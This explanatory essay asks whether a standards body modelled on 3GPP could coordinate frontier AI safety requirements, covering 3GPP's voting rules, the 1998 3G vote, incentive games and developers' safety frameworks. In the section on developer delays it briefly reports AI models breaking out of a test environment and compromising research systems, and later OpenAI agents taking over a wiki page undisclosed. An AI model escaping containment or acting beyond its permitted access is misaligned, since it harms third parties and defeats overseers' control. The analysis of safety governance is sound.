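# Could Standards Bodies Like Those in Mobile Telecom Coordinate Safety Requirements for Frontier AI?

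## How mobile network standards are made, and how AI safety requirements are set today

A standards body is an organisation in which companies, governments or experts agree on common technical documents under fixed procedures. Mobile telecommunications depends on one called the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which dates from 1998. Its specifications cover a whole mobile network: the radio link to the phone, the core network behind the base stations, and the services that run over both. Competing manufacturers and operators write these documents together and update them on a common timetable. The companies that build the most capable AI models have no comparable arrangement for safety, and each largely writes its own requirements. Given the record of mobile standards, a similar body might be able to write common ones.

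### What a phone and a network must agree on

A phone has to work with network equipment made by other companies, in every country its owner visits, so manufacturers have to agree on many technical details. When someone switches the phone on, it searches for a synchronisation signal, a known pattern that every base station broadcasts. To read anything further, it must use the same waveform (the form of the radio signal), modulation (the way the signal carries ones and zeros) and error-correcting code as the base station. It then exchanges a fixed sequence of messages with the core network, which checks the subscription and sets up encryption. More messages pass when the owner moves and one base station hands the connection to the next. If the phone and the network differ on any of this, the connection fails.

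*6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how detailed the decisions are for 6G. At a plenary meeting in June 2026, 3GPP's radio group conditionally agreed to support another variant of the type of error-correcting code that 5G uses for data. It put off a possible refinement of the modulation until September. It also gave one of its working groups a few months to decide whether 6G base stations should divide their work between components as 5G ones do, which matters to any operator that wants to buy those components from different makers. A security group is studying seven areas, including subscriber authentication, and is planning for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

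### The generations, from GSM to 6G

The second generation (2G) replaced analogue phones with digital ones. Its most successful system, GSM, began as a European project and entered commercial service in 1991. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, maintained the GSM specifications until 3GPP took over, according to the textbook excerpt in GlobalSpec's *Introduction to 3G Mobile Communications*. The third generation added usable internet access, the fourth made mobile broadband common, and the fifth increased speeds again and reduced delays, partly to serve machines rather than people.

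The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, also gives each generation from 3G onward an official name. The dates below for 3G to 5G come from the ITU's *IMT Family History* (2023).

| Generation | ITU name | Performance requirements | First radio specifications from the ITU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3G | IMT-2000 | February 1997 | May 2000 |
| 4G | IMT-Advanced | 2008 | January 2012 |
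| 5G | IMT-2020 | 2017 | February 2021 |
| 6G | IMT-2030 | draft agreed February 2026 | expected in 2030 |

These dates refer to documents, not services. Operators opened the first commercial 5G networks in 2019, well before the ITU published its 5G specifications, because they could build from 3GPP's documents.

The table also doesn't show how the source of the technology changed. For 3G, the ITU recognised several incompatible systems, and a separate partnership called 3GPP2 specified one of the main rivals to 3GPP's system. With 4G and 5G, most of the industry moved to 3GPP's technology, and 3GPP now calls itself the focal point for the vast majority of mobile systems beyond 3G.

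Engineers measure progress in releases, which are dated, complete sets of 3GPP specifications. A generation, such as 5G, is a looser label that spans several releases. Release 20 contains the 6G studies alongside further work on 5G. Release 21 will contain the first 6G specifications, and 3GPP plans to complete it in March 2029, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026). Ngo and colleagues expect commercial 6G networks around 2030.

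### Who owns 3GPP and who does the work

Despite its influence, 3GPP is "not a legal entity" but a collaborative activity between seven regional standards bodies, according to the Working Procedures that took effect on 13 January 2026 (3GPP, 2026). These bodies, called Organizational Partners, are ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TSDSI in India, TTA in South Korea, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. They set general policy, open and close the main technical groups, supply money and staff, and jointly own the copyright in everything 3GPP produces. They must also confirm every year that 3GPP will continue.

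A 3GPP specification does not formally become a standard until one of the partners adopts it through its own national or regional process. The Working Procedures recommend that partners leave the technical content unchanged, so the same engineering text can become both a European standard and a Chinese one. Where a country or region has its own legal requirement, the specification includes it as an option, and the technical groups are not supposed to debate whether it belongs there. This allows 3GPP to accommodate differences in national law without resolving them.

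To join 3GPP, a company must first join an Organizational Partner and then register as an Individual Member. A large corporate group may hold several memberships through different partners. Members undertake to contribute to the technical work and to use the results "to the extent feasible". According to Devopedia, a wiki for software developers, 3GPP had more than 800 Individual Members in October 2022, including Ericsson, Huawei, Qualcomm and AT&T, as well as Airbus, the Indian university IIT Bombay and the British regulator Ofcom.

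Industry associations can take part as Market Representation Partners, of which there were 26 in the same count. They advise on market requirements but have no authority to publish standards. Prospective partners can attend as observers but have no part in decisions. None of the categories reserves a place for phone users or the general public. To have a say, a consumer group would have to join one of the seven standards bodies and send engineers to the meetings. This makes some sense for radio engineering, since customers and manufacturers both mostly want the phone to work, but it would be harder to defend in a body that decided how much risk other people should bear.

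The top body is the Project Co-ordination Group, which meets at least twice a year. Each Organizational Partner normally sends up to five representatives. The group sets the overall time frame, gives final approval to new pieces of work, appoints the chairs whom the main technical groups have elected, and hears appeals, but it does not write specifications.

Three technical specification groups do that, with sixteen working groups under them. One group covers the radio network, another covers the core network and terminals, and the third covers services and the overall system. The third is also responsible for keeping the work of all three consistent. The three groups hold plenary meetings every quarter. 3GPP's *Mobile News* reported more than 1,900 experts at a single week of working group meetings in Maastricht in August 2024, and more than 590 delegates came to the June 2026 plenaries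 in Singapore.

A new 3GPP feature starts with a proposal supported by at least four Individual Members, who are expected to do some of the drafting. One or more named rapporteurs track progress. Usually the group first does a feasibility study, which ends in a Technical Report. If the group goes ahead, it writes a Technical Specification, which contains binding provisions for anyone who claims to follow it. Members submit written contributions, the working group debates them, and the parent group approves the result, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. 3GPP has a support team for logistics and administration, but the members provide the technical content, so a company that sends no engineers has little influence on the text, and a subject that no company wants to work on does not get a specification.

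### What the ITU does and what 3GPP does

The ITU decides what a new generation of mobile networks has to achieve before 3GPP's engineers finish designing it. For 6G, the ITU began with a general framework in November 2023. In February 2026 an ITU working party agreed on a draft with 20 minimum performance requirements, seven of them new, according to the ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). The working party's parent group scheduled formal approval for 1 December 2026. By June the working party had also drafted guidelines for evaluating candidate technologies, according to the ITU's workshop notice (2026).

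The requirements set minimum performance and leave the method open. For 5G, the ITU required a peak download rate of 20 gigabits per second under ideal conditions, but let those proposing a technology choose the waveform and code.

The ITU's *Invitation for submission of proposals for candidate radio interface technologies* (2024) is addressed to governments, companies and universities in its membership. The resolution behind it also provides for inviting outside organisations and for giving every proposal an equal opportunity. Submissions for 6G open in February 2027 and close in February 2029. Independent evaluation groups registered with the ITU then report on whether each candidate meets the requirements, and the ITU writes its own specifications based on those reports. In practice, most of the 6G material will probably come from 3GPP and be submitted by its American partner ATIS, according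 to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *PRELIMINARY DRAFT NEW ITU-R WP 5D REPORT* (2026).

The ITU, whose members include governments, sets the target. 3GPP, an industry partnership, designs a technology to meet it, and outside evaluators check the design. The ITU's calendar also gives 3GPP a deadline that none of the competing companies controls. This arrangement is attractive as a model for AI safety, but its scope is limited. The ITU's role stops at the radio interface, and 3GPP specifies the core network without it. The evaluators examine a proposed technology, largely by calculation and simulation, and not the phones and base stations that people will later buy. The ITU cautions that its requirements do not guarantee performance in real deployments.

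3GPP has also begun to work on AI, but only on AI inside mobile networks, where a model might predict radio conditions or steer an antenna beam. Juan Montojo, an engineer at Qualcomm who leads one of the relevant projects, said at a conference in February 2025 that there were no plans to specify the models themselves, as 3GPP (2025) reported. The groups work instead on how to collect data for a model, monitor its performance, switch it on and off, and test that devices behave consistently. Ngo and colleagues found the same division between models and the procedures around them in the 6G work of 2026. They interpret it as a bet that common procedures will be enough to make different vendors' products work together, and note that trials have not yet confirmed this. The work serves interoperability and the operator's control of the network, and 3GPP's field does not include questions such as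 whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon.

### Who sets safety requirements for frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models, and each usually releases a new flagship within months of its last one. People sometimes speak of "generations" of AI models, as in mobile telecom, but the word refers only to one developer's successive models. No outside body defines when a generation starts or what it must achieve.

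As of December 2026, the most detailed safety requirements for frontier AI models are in the developers' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks are organised around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards are required.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people make known kinds of weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. Anthropic first acted on an earlier wording of the lower threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but the company could no longer rule that out, so it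 added filters against weapons-related requests and tightened its security against theft of the model. Anthropic chose the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and decided which safeguards were sufficient, whereas the mobile system divides those tasks among several organisations.

Laws have started to impose safety obligations on AI developers. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks to society at large. Both laws let developers decide much of the technical substance, including exactly where a threshold lies. Leading developers have also made voluntary commitments, most recently in an accord with the White House in September 2026. A planned industry body would write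 common rules for its members.

Unlike telecom, AI has plenty of documents but no settled procedure for turning them into one. Rival AI developers could copy 3GPP by meeting every quarter, agreeing on thresholds, tests and safeguards, and issuing a new release before each round of models. Whether that would work depends on which features of 3GPP made it successful and whether they also work for safety. Several features may have contributed: members needed each other's products to work together, decision rules kept a few objectors from blocking everything, and members had a timetable, income from patents, and customers who would not buy equipment that failed the tests.

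## Why competing firms follow a telecom standard, and whether they would follow a safety standard

A manufacturer that departs from 3GPP's specifications harms mainly itself, because its phones won't connect to other companies' networks. An AI developer that skips a safety test may save money and release its next model sooner, while other people bear most of the added risk. Abbott and Snidal (2001), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, built a theory of standards around this contrast. They distinguish standards that address a coordination problem, in which each firm does best by doing what the others do, from standards that address a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which all firms do better if they all comply, but each does better still if it alone does not.

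A compatibility standard, such as 3GPP's radio specification, addresses the coordination problem, while an externality standard addresses the dilemma. An externality is a cost, such as pollution, that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford interview study by Roberts and Ziosi, notes that industry writes compatibility standards with little encouragement, but standards against harm typically need support from regulation, reputation or commercial pressure.

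Compatibility standards also benefit from network effects, meaning that each user of a system gains from its other users. A phone that works on every operator's network is worth more than one that works on a single network. As more operators adopt a system, manufacturers make more equipment for it, prices fall, and the next operator has more reason to join. A firm that leaves loses both the compatibility and the wider choice of cheaper equipment.

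### A standard that firms keep to without policing

Suppose two manufacturers must each choose between designs A and B. Firm 1 has invested in A and Firm 2 in B, so each earns more if both choose its design. If they choose differently, their products don't work together and neither sells any. The numbers below are invented profits, with Firm 1's listed first.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
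|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both firms have settled on A, Firm 2 would still prefer that both had chosen B, which would earn it 3 instead of 2. But switching alone would cut Firm 2's payoff from 2 to 0, and Firm 1's from 3 to 0, so both firms stay with A without anyone having to inspect or fine them.

The difficulty is in choosing the same design. If the firms can't talk and have to guess, the balanced strategy is for each to pick its own favourite 60% of the time. They then end up with different designs 52% of the time and earn 1.2 each on average. If they meet and agree on either design, even the firm that loses the argument earns 2. So a firm that expects to lose still has a reason to attend and accept the result, and the body that holds the meeting needs no power to punish.

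In practice, firms that adopt incompatible standards do better than the zero payoffs imply. The rival 3G systems lasted for years because each had enough customers to support its manufacturers. The industry later moved to 3GPP's technology, as one would expect if a larger network is worth more to everyone on it.

### A standard that each firm gains by skipping

Now suppose that two AI developers have agreed on a set of safety tests and safeguards. Each can comply or quietly skip them.

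| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 complies | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm 1 skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm 2 complies, Firm 1 can raise its profit from 3 to 4 by skipping. If Firm 2 skips, Firm 1 can raise its profit from 1 to 2 by skipping too. Firm 2 has the same incentives, so both skip and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by complying. Signing an agreement doesn't help by itself, since each firm would still earn more by skipping after it signs.

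A penalty can make compliance the better choice, but only if its expected cost, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, exceeds 1. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 4, which is as much as a firm earns in its best year of cheating, and with a 10% chance it must exceed 10. When detection is unlikely, the necessary penalty can be more than a company is able to pay, so whoever imposes it, whether a government, a large customer or an insurer, needs a reliable way to see what the developer does.

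Developers also compete again with every new model, so each could punish a rival for skipping the standard. Suppose each firm complies until it catches the other skipping, and then skips for good. A firm that skips gains 1 now, but if its rival finds out, it earns 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If detection is certain, complying is the better choice as long as the firm values the next round at least half as much as this one. With a 25% chance of detection, it has to value the next round at least 80% as much. A developer that expects the next model or two to decide the market probably won't value later rounds that highly.

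Both versions assume that the firms would rather all comply than all skip the safety measures. This is plausible for measures against model theft, which also protect the model's owner. It is less obvious for measures that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, because almost all the victims would be outside the industry. If the firms earned more when they all skipped such measures, they would have no dilemma among themselves and could agree on a weak standard. A body made up only of developers might then write poor requirements even if it could enforce them perfectly.

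### What could make skipping expensive

An AI developer can save money by skipping safety measures. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also described "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer runs such monitoring during training, so a company that dropped it would save the money without losing sales.

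But the invented penalty in the game could correspond to several real costs, such as court-awarded damages after an accident. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that developers will discount this threat because a catastrophe would bankrupt them whatever the court decided. A company can't lose more than it has, and at low detection rates the penalty required in the game is larger than that.

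Insurance has a similar limit. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, with the government covering damage above that. OpenAI defines severe harm from AI as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $500 million policy would cover 0.5% of the first $100 billion. Thomas also notes that cybersecurity insurers struggled for decades because their data was secret and quickly became outdated. They have recently reduced risk, mostly by insisting on familiar practices such as prompt software updates. This suggests AI insurers could enforce basic security but would have trouble judging a new safeguard.

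In some industries, a dominant retailer can require all its suppliers to hold a certificate, and they comply to keep its business. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to work less well for AI, because companies in every sector use the same general-purpose models and no single buyer dominates. A bank may also care much more about whether a model leaks its data than about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

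Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which safety practices attract employees, and sometimes customers and good press, so rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has a stake in this account, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The Race to the Top should work best for practices that job candidates can see. An experienced researcher might well learn during interviews how a company tests its models, but customers rarely find this out.

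One company's accident can also hurt the others. In August 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems, members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). This gives every developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself, because it bears only part of the damage it causes. If skipping creates an expected loss of 1.5, divided equally between two firms, the firm that skips loses 0.75 and still gains overall, and with six firms it loses only 0.25.

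However, shared damage can persuade an industry to police itself. American nuclear operators set up a body to do this after the Three Mile Island accident, as Thomas recounts, though a government regulator was already watching them closely.

Governments have also shown that they can stop a release. In 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models (Fortune, July 2026). Losses that large would worry any developer. But officials acted because of what the models could do, and a developer with excellent safeguards might have suffered just as much. A penalty encourages firms to follow a safety standard only if it falls more heavily on those that don't.

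### What developers have done

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

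Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened its promise in anticipation.

The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends the much stricter requirement that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers couldn't reliably get past the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. The difference between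 the columns is roughly the added safety that Anthropic thinks it can't promise alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addressed the same problem a year earlier. Section 4.3 covers cases where another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The table compares this section with the three commitments in Anthropic's appendix on competitors.

| Clause | Condition concerning rivals | Response |
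|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when it leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
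| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI, when a rival is careless | Rigorous confirmation that the rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own safeguards, under conditions |

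Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if, roughly, it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Its promises to delay apply if it has no close rival at that level, or if all its close rivals are careful. They don't apply if one close rival is careless, which is the situation in the game where a firm loses out by complying. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

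OpenAI's clause does cover a careless rival, and it lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards in response. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI therefore can't simply copy the worst developer, but that developer's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass once a careless release has raised that risk, because any further increase looks smaller by comparison. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

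Clauses like these can also support cooperation, which firms sustain in the repeated game by complying for as long as others do. Anthropic's second commitment comes close to that strategy, but Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether a scenario applies. A standards body could help, even without the power to punish, by having every developer run the same tests and publish results that the others can check.

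Comparison with rivals can also lead developers to strengthen their safeguards. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison of the rules that developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The industry's best practice then becomes the reference point.

Developers have sometimes accepted major delays without any agreement to do so. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it would slow the model's development as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and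 kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Neither company would have done this in the simple game, so the game leaves something out, possibly that the safeguards also protected the companies. OpenAI acted after its models broke out of a test environment and compromised both its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had its own reasons to want better containment, though it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. The framework also gave OpenAI considerable flexibility. It required a halt only until the company had specified adequate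 safeguards, and some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

The weakened promises also call for caution. Thomas argues that competition left Anthropic no choice, but *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintained that specific commitments had been a mistake in the first place. A company that says it can't act alone also gives itself an excuse not to. The texts are therefore good evidence of what the companies have promised, but weaker evidence of their reasons.

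In the game, both firms would welcome a penalty that applied to both, because it would raise their profits from 2 to 3. The companies' public positions fit this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) called for collective action among developers and government measures that "shift incentives". Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, had said more bluntly in July, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also reported the main objection, that American developers and officials fear losing the lead to China. A standard that covered only some of the competitors would leave the rest free to skip its requirements.

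The dilemma seems to describe the direction of the pressure correctly but exaggerate its strength. Reputation, self-protection and fear of governments lead developers to maintain some expensive precautions. But these motives have not been enough for Anthropic to maintain an unconditional promise for the most dangerous models, where developers would lose the most by waiting.

### Safety problems with a compatibility element

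Some safety measures work only if different companies' systems are compatible. Roberts and Ziosi observe that demand for compatibility standards has been low for advanced AI so far, because models from different companies rarely need to connect. They list some exceptions, including standards for moving data between cloud services and for using AI in telecom networks. Labeling AI-generated content, identifying AI agents and reporting incidents could create more demand for compatibility standards than these exceptions do.

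Content provenance is a record of where an image, video or text came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with OpenAI on its steering committee, publishes a common format for labels that carry this record. The format makes labelling easier, and it has network effects because a label is useful only if other companies' cameras, editing programs and websites can read it. But a developer whose customers want to pass off generated images as photographs still gains by leaving the label out, and anyone who copies an image can strip the label.

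Developers have a stronger incentive to follow a standard for agent identification. An AI agent that books a flight or moves money has to use websites its developer doesn't control, and the operators of those sites may want to know who runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. If most operators admitted only agents with a recognised identifier, a developer that ignored the standard would lose access, much like a phone maker that ignores 3GPP. The incentive disappears if operators mostly use the identifier to block agents or charge them more, because developers would then do better with agents that pass for human visitors.

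A common format for incident reports would let regulators and rival developers compare cases and spot repeated failures. It would also save developers work. OpenAI already checks incidents against the reporting duties in several laws, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet both Californian and European requirements. Agreeing on the fields in a form is a coordination problem, but a shared form would not give companies a reason to fill it in honestly, since the company that reports a failure bears the embarrassment while the others learn from it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

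Legal requirements can give firms another reason to want a common standard. Abbott and Snidal distinguish physical harms from the effects that one country's policies have on people elsewhere. A developer that sells worldwide would rather run one test that every regulator accepts than a different test for each. Once several governments require testing, developers and regulators all gain from a shared method, and choosing one is much like choosing between designs A and B. A body like 3GPP could then be very useful. Governments would still have to require the test, and someone would have to decide what result is good enough, because a developer gains from a common test even if the pass mark is low.

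## How rivals reach a decision: consensus, votes and appeals

Companies that all want a common standard can still disagree about what it should contain. When 3GPP has to vote, a proposal needs 71% to pass, so a fairly small minority can block it. This threshold has worked for radio engineering, where most companies lose money until they agree. But a company that dislikes a proposed safety rule may prefer to delay agreement indefinitely.

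### From a proposal to a vote

Under 3GPP's Working Procedures, once a new piece of work has four supporters and a technical group's approval, the Project Co-ordination Group adopts it unless a member or partner raises a substantial objection by the end of the following month. If the work makes no progress for about six months, the technical group considers stopping it.

A change that a working group accepts gets the status "agreed" and becomes final when the parent group marks it "approved". *Two ways of deciding*, a chapter of an online course on telecom standards, counts 97,521 approved documents in 3GPP's records. Another 16,137 are marked "not pursued", a softer term that 3GPP adopted because some groups would no longer accept "rejected".

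At each stage the chair looks for consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of those concerned. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and the chair can test for it informally, for example with a show of hands. The chair has a lot of discretion in judging whether an objection is substantial and whether the companies behind it are important enough to count. Groups can also decide by email between meetings, and a member that doesn't reply in time counts as agreeing.

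If there is no consensus, the chair can call a vote. Each voting member has one vote, though there is a cap for companies in the same group. A proposal passes if at least 71% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, are in favour. In a meeting, at least 30% of the voting members must take part. A member can carry proxies for up to five others, so one delegate may cast six votes. Proxies from companies that haven't checked in don't count towards the 30%.

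If a group has 100 voting members and 30 of them vote in person, 22 votes are enough to pass a proposal and nine are enough to stop it. The result also applies to the other 70, which gives members a reason to attend. A company gains its vote at the second meeting it attends and loses it after missing three ordinary in-person meetings in a row. People who join an in-person meeting online can't vote or formally object. At one plenary in June 2026, 568 people registered but only 365 checked in, according to *Inside one plenary*.

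In a 3GPP vote, the chair must phrase the question so that "yes" means doing something. To choose between A and B, the group votes on A, and if A fails, it votes on B. Both can fail, since a 60% majority isn't enough for either, so a technical question may stay open indefinitely. Elections of chairs always produce a winner, because in the last ballot the candidate with more votes wins.

Members rarely vote on technical matters. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists only 17 such ballots between March 2021 and May 2025, and several of those came in pairs on the same dispute. The 71% rule probably matters more than the small number of votes suggests, because companies that can guess how a vote would end will bargain with that result in mind.

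### When one or two companies keep objecting

A company could still slow everything down by objecting to every proposal and forcing a vote each time. The 3GPP rules of July 2000 already had the 71% threshold but no remedy for this. 3GPP later added the "working agreement", a tentative decision that the chair can declare when a substantial majority favours one approach and a small minority won't give way.

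The group carries on as the majority wants, and 3GPP posts the decision on its website. The decision stands unless a member organisation challenges it at least seven days before the next suitable meeting. If one does, the members vote, this time with no quorum required, and the majority needs 71% again. If it falls short, the group has to reverse every change it made based on the agreement and seek consensus again.

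The majority therefore needs as many votes as before, but the objectors now have to take the next step, and do so openly. Most objectors don't take that step. 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements* lists 59 separate decisions of this kind from 2011 to August 2024.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it in time | 37 |
| The objectors withdrew | 7 |
| The members found a compromise | 7 |
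| A vote confirmed it | 3 |
| A vote overturned it | 5 |

The majority lost five of the eight decisions that ended in a vote, so chairs sometimes underestimate the opposition. In March 2019, for example, the radio group approved three changes over the objections of two companies. At the next plenary, more than 29% of the votes went against the changes, which was enough to make the group undo them.

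Some of these disputes resemble arguments about safety. In 2014 a working group limited the transmission power of certain phones to protect the emergency services' radio systems. It did so over Qualcomm's continued objections, and nobody challenged the decision. In 2019 another group moved a feature from Release 16 to Release 17 because its security solution wasn't ready, with twelve companies in favour and two against. So competitors can agree to protect outsiders, or to hold something back until it is secure. But regulators are closely involved in radio. In a different dispute in 2014, the association of European regulators had written to the group to ask for a common limit on interference.

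A member that opposes the chair's ruling on a vote can appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group, but the ruling stands unless the group overturns it. A member that thinks a chair is biased can have the objection recorded in the minutes and then take it to the same group. Members must exhaust these appeals before they sue. Each of the seven Organizational Partners has one vote on an appeal, and the threshold is again 71%, or five of the seven votes. These partners are standards bodies whose own members include the companies in the dispute. This may be good enough for disputes about procedure, but the losers in a dispute about public safety would include people who belong to none of the seven bodies.

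### The vote on 3G in January 1998

ETSI's mobile committee faced the best-known test of the 71% rule shortly before 3GPP existed, when it had to choose the radio interface for Europe's 3G system. Two of the four candidates, W-CDMA and TD-CDMA, had serious support. Both let many phones share a frequency by giving each signal its own code, but TD-CDMA also divided time into slots.

Ericsson, Nokia, NEC and most operators wanted W-CDMA, according to Ericsson's *Drama at ETSI*. Alcatel, Bosch, Italtel, Motorola, Nortel, Siemens and Sony wanted TD-CDMA. An indicative vote in Madrid went 716 to 509 for W-CDMA, or 58.5% in favor. These totals far exceed the number of members because ETSI weighted its votes. The committee put off the decision until a meeting in Paris on 28 and 29 January.

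In Paris, six French and German operators asked for another eight weeks to find a compromise, but the committee couldn't agree on the extension either, according to ETSI's *Executive Summary SMG#24bis* (1998). BT suggested letting ETSI's General Assembly decide if the committee could not. The committee voted after others replied that much the same members would vote in the General Assembly, so the result would hardly change.

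| Candidate | Share of weighted votes |
|---|---|
| W-CDMA | 61.1% |
| TD-CDMA | 38.7% |
| Wideband TDMA | 0.2% |
| Fourth candidate | 0% |

The 198 members who took part cast 1,523 weighted votes for candidates and another 163 as abstentions. W-CDMA received about 930 votes and needed 1,082. Even with every abstention, it would have reached only 65%. Weeks of lobbying since Madrid had gained it less than three percentage points, so both sides could see that another vote was unlikely to settle the matter.

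The next day, all seven of TD-CDMA's main backers joined Ericsson and Nokia in proposing a compromise. The standard would use W-CDMA where 3G radio spectrum came in pairs, with one frequency for sending and another for receiving, and TD-CDMA in the unpaired spectrum, where phone and base station would have to take turns on one frequency. The meeting paused while delegates contacted their companies. More than a dozen other companies added their names, and the committee adopted the plan by consensus.

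Some members still had doubts. The Austrian operator said it would abstain because the patent situation was unclear and two technologies might cost more than one. T-Mobil warned that companies might save money by building equipment for the paired bands only. RCR Wireless' *ETSI REACHES 3G CONSENSUS* reported that TD-CDMA would mainly serve indoor users who don't move around much, a smaller role than its backers had wanted. Karlsson and Lugn, in their history of Ericsson, quote a contemporary article that called the result a compromise on paper and more or less a total victory for W-CDMA. Ericsson had backed W-CDMA, but the division of the spectrum fits that description.

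So a minority of 39% could not get its own technology adopted, but it could block a decision that excluded it. A settlement was possible partly because the spectrum happened to come in two kinds, which gave the engineers something to divide. Also, no manufacturer could sell equipment for a European 3G standard that didn't exist, so the minority had good reason to accept much less than half.

### Deciding without votes

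The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, does not vote. Its working group guidelines, RFC 2418, call for "rough consensus", which requires agreement from well over half of the active participants but not all of them. A later document, RFC 7282, says the chair should ask whether the group has understood and answered each objection, however many people raise it. According to *Two ways of deciding*, one person with an unanswered objection can delay a decision, but twenty people who simply dislike a design can't.

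Chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for or against an idea, because a show of hands looks too much like a vote. If the chair finds rough consensus, the group gets a last chance to comment. A steering group then reviews the document and invites comments from the entire IETF, including people who never took part in the work.

This is attractive for AI safety because a single researcher who had found a flaw in a test could hold it up until someone fixed the flaw, while a developer who objected only to the expense could not. But the developer would probably say instead that the test doesn't measure the danger properly, and since the science is young, it would often be right. The chair would then have to decide whether the group had answered the objection, so every developer would have a strong interest in who the chair was.

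### What money did to the IETF

In the early 1990s about half of the IETF's participants came from private companies, and by 2001 more than 80% did. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the American Economic Review in 2012) measured how much this shift slowed the IETF's work.

The study starts from a model of bargaining. Each firm on a committee sponsors its own technology, and the technologies improve over time. In each round, the firm with the best proposal asks the others to accept it, and can offer concessions such as cheaper patent licences. Everyone has to agree. A firm that would lose the argument accepts if

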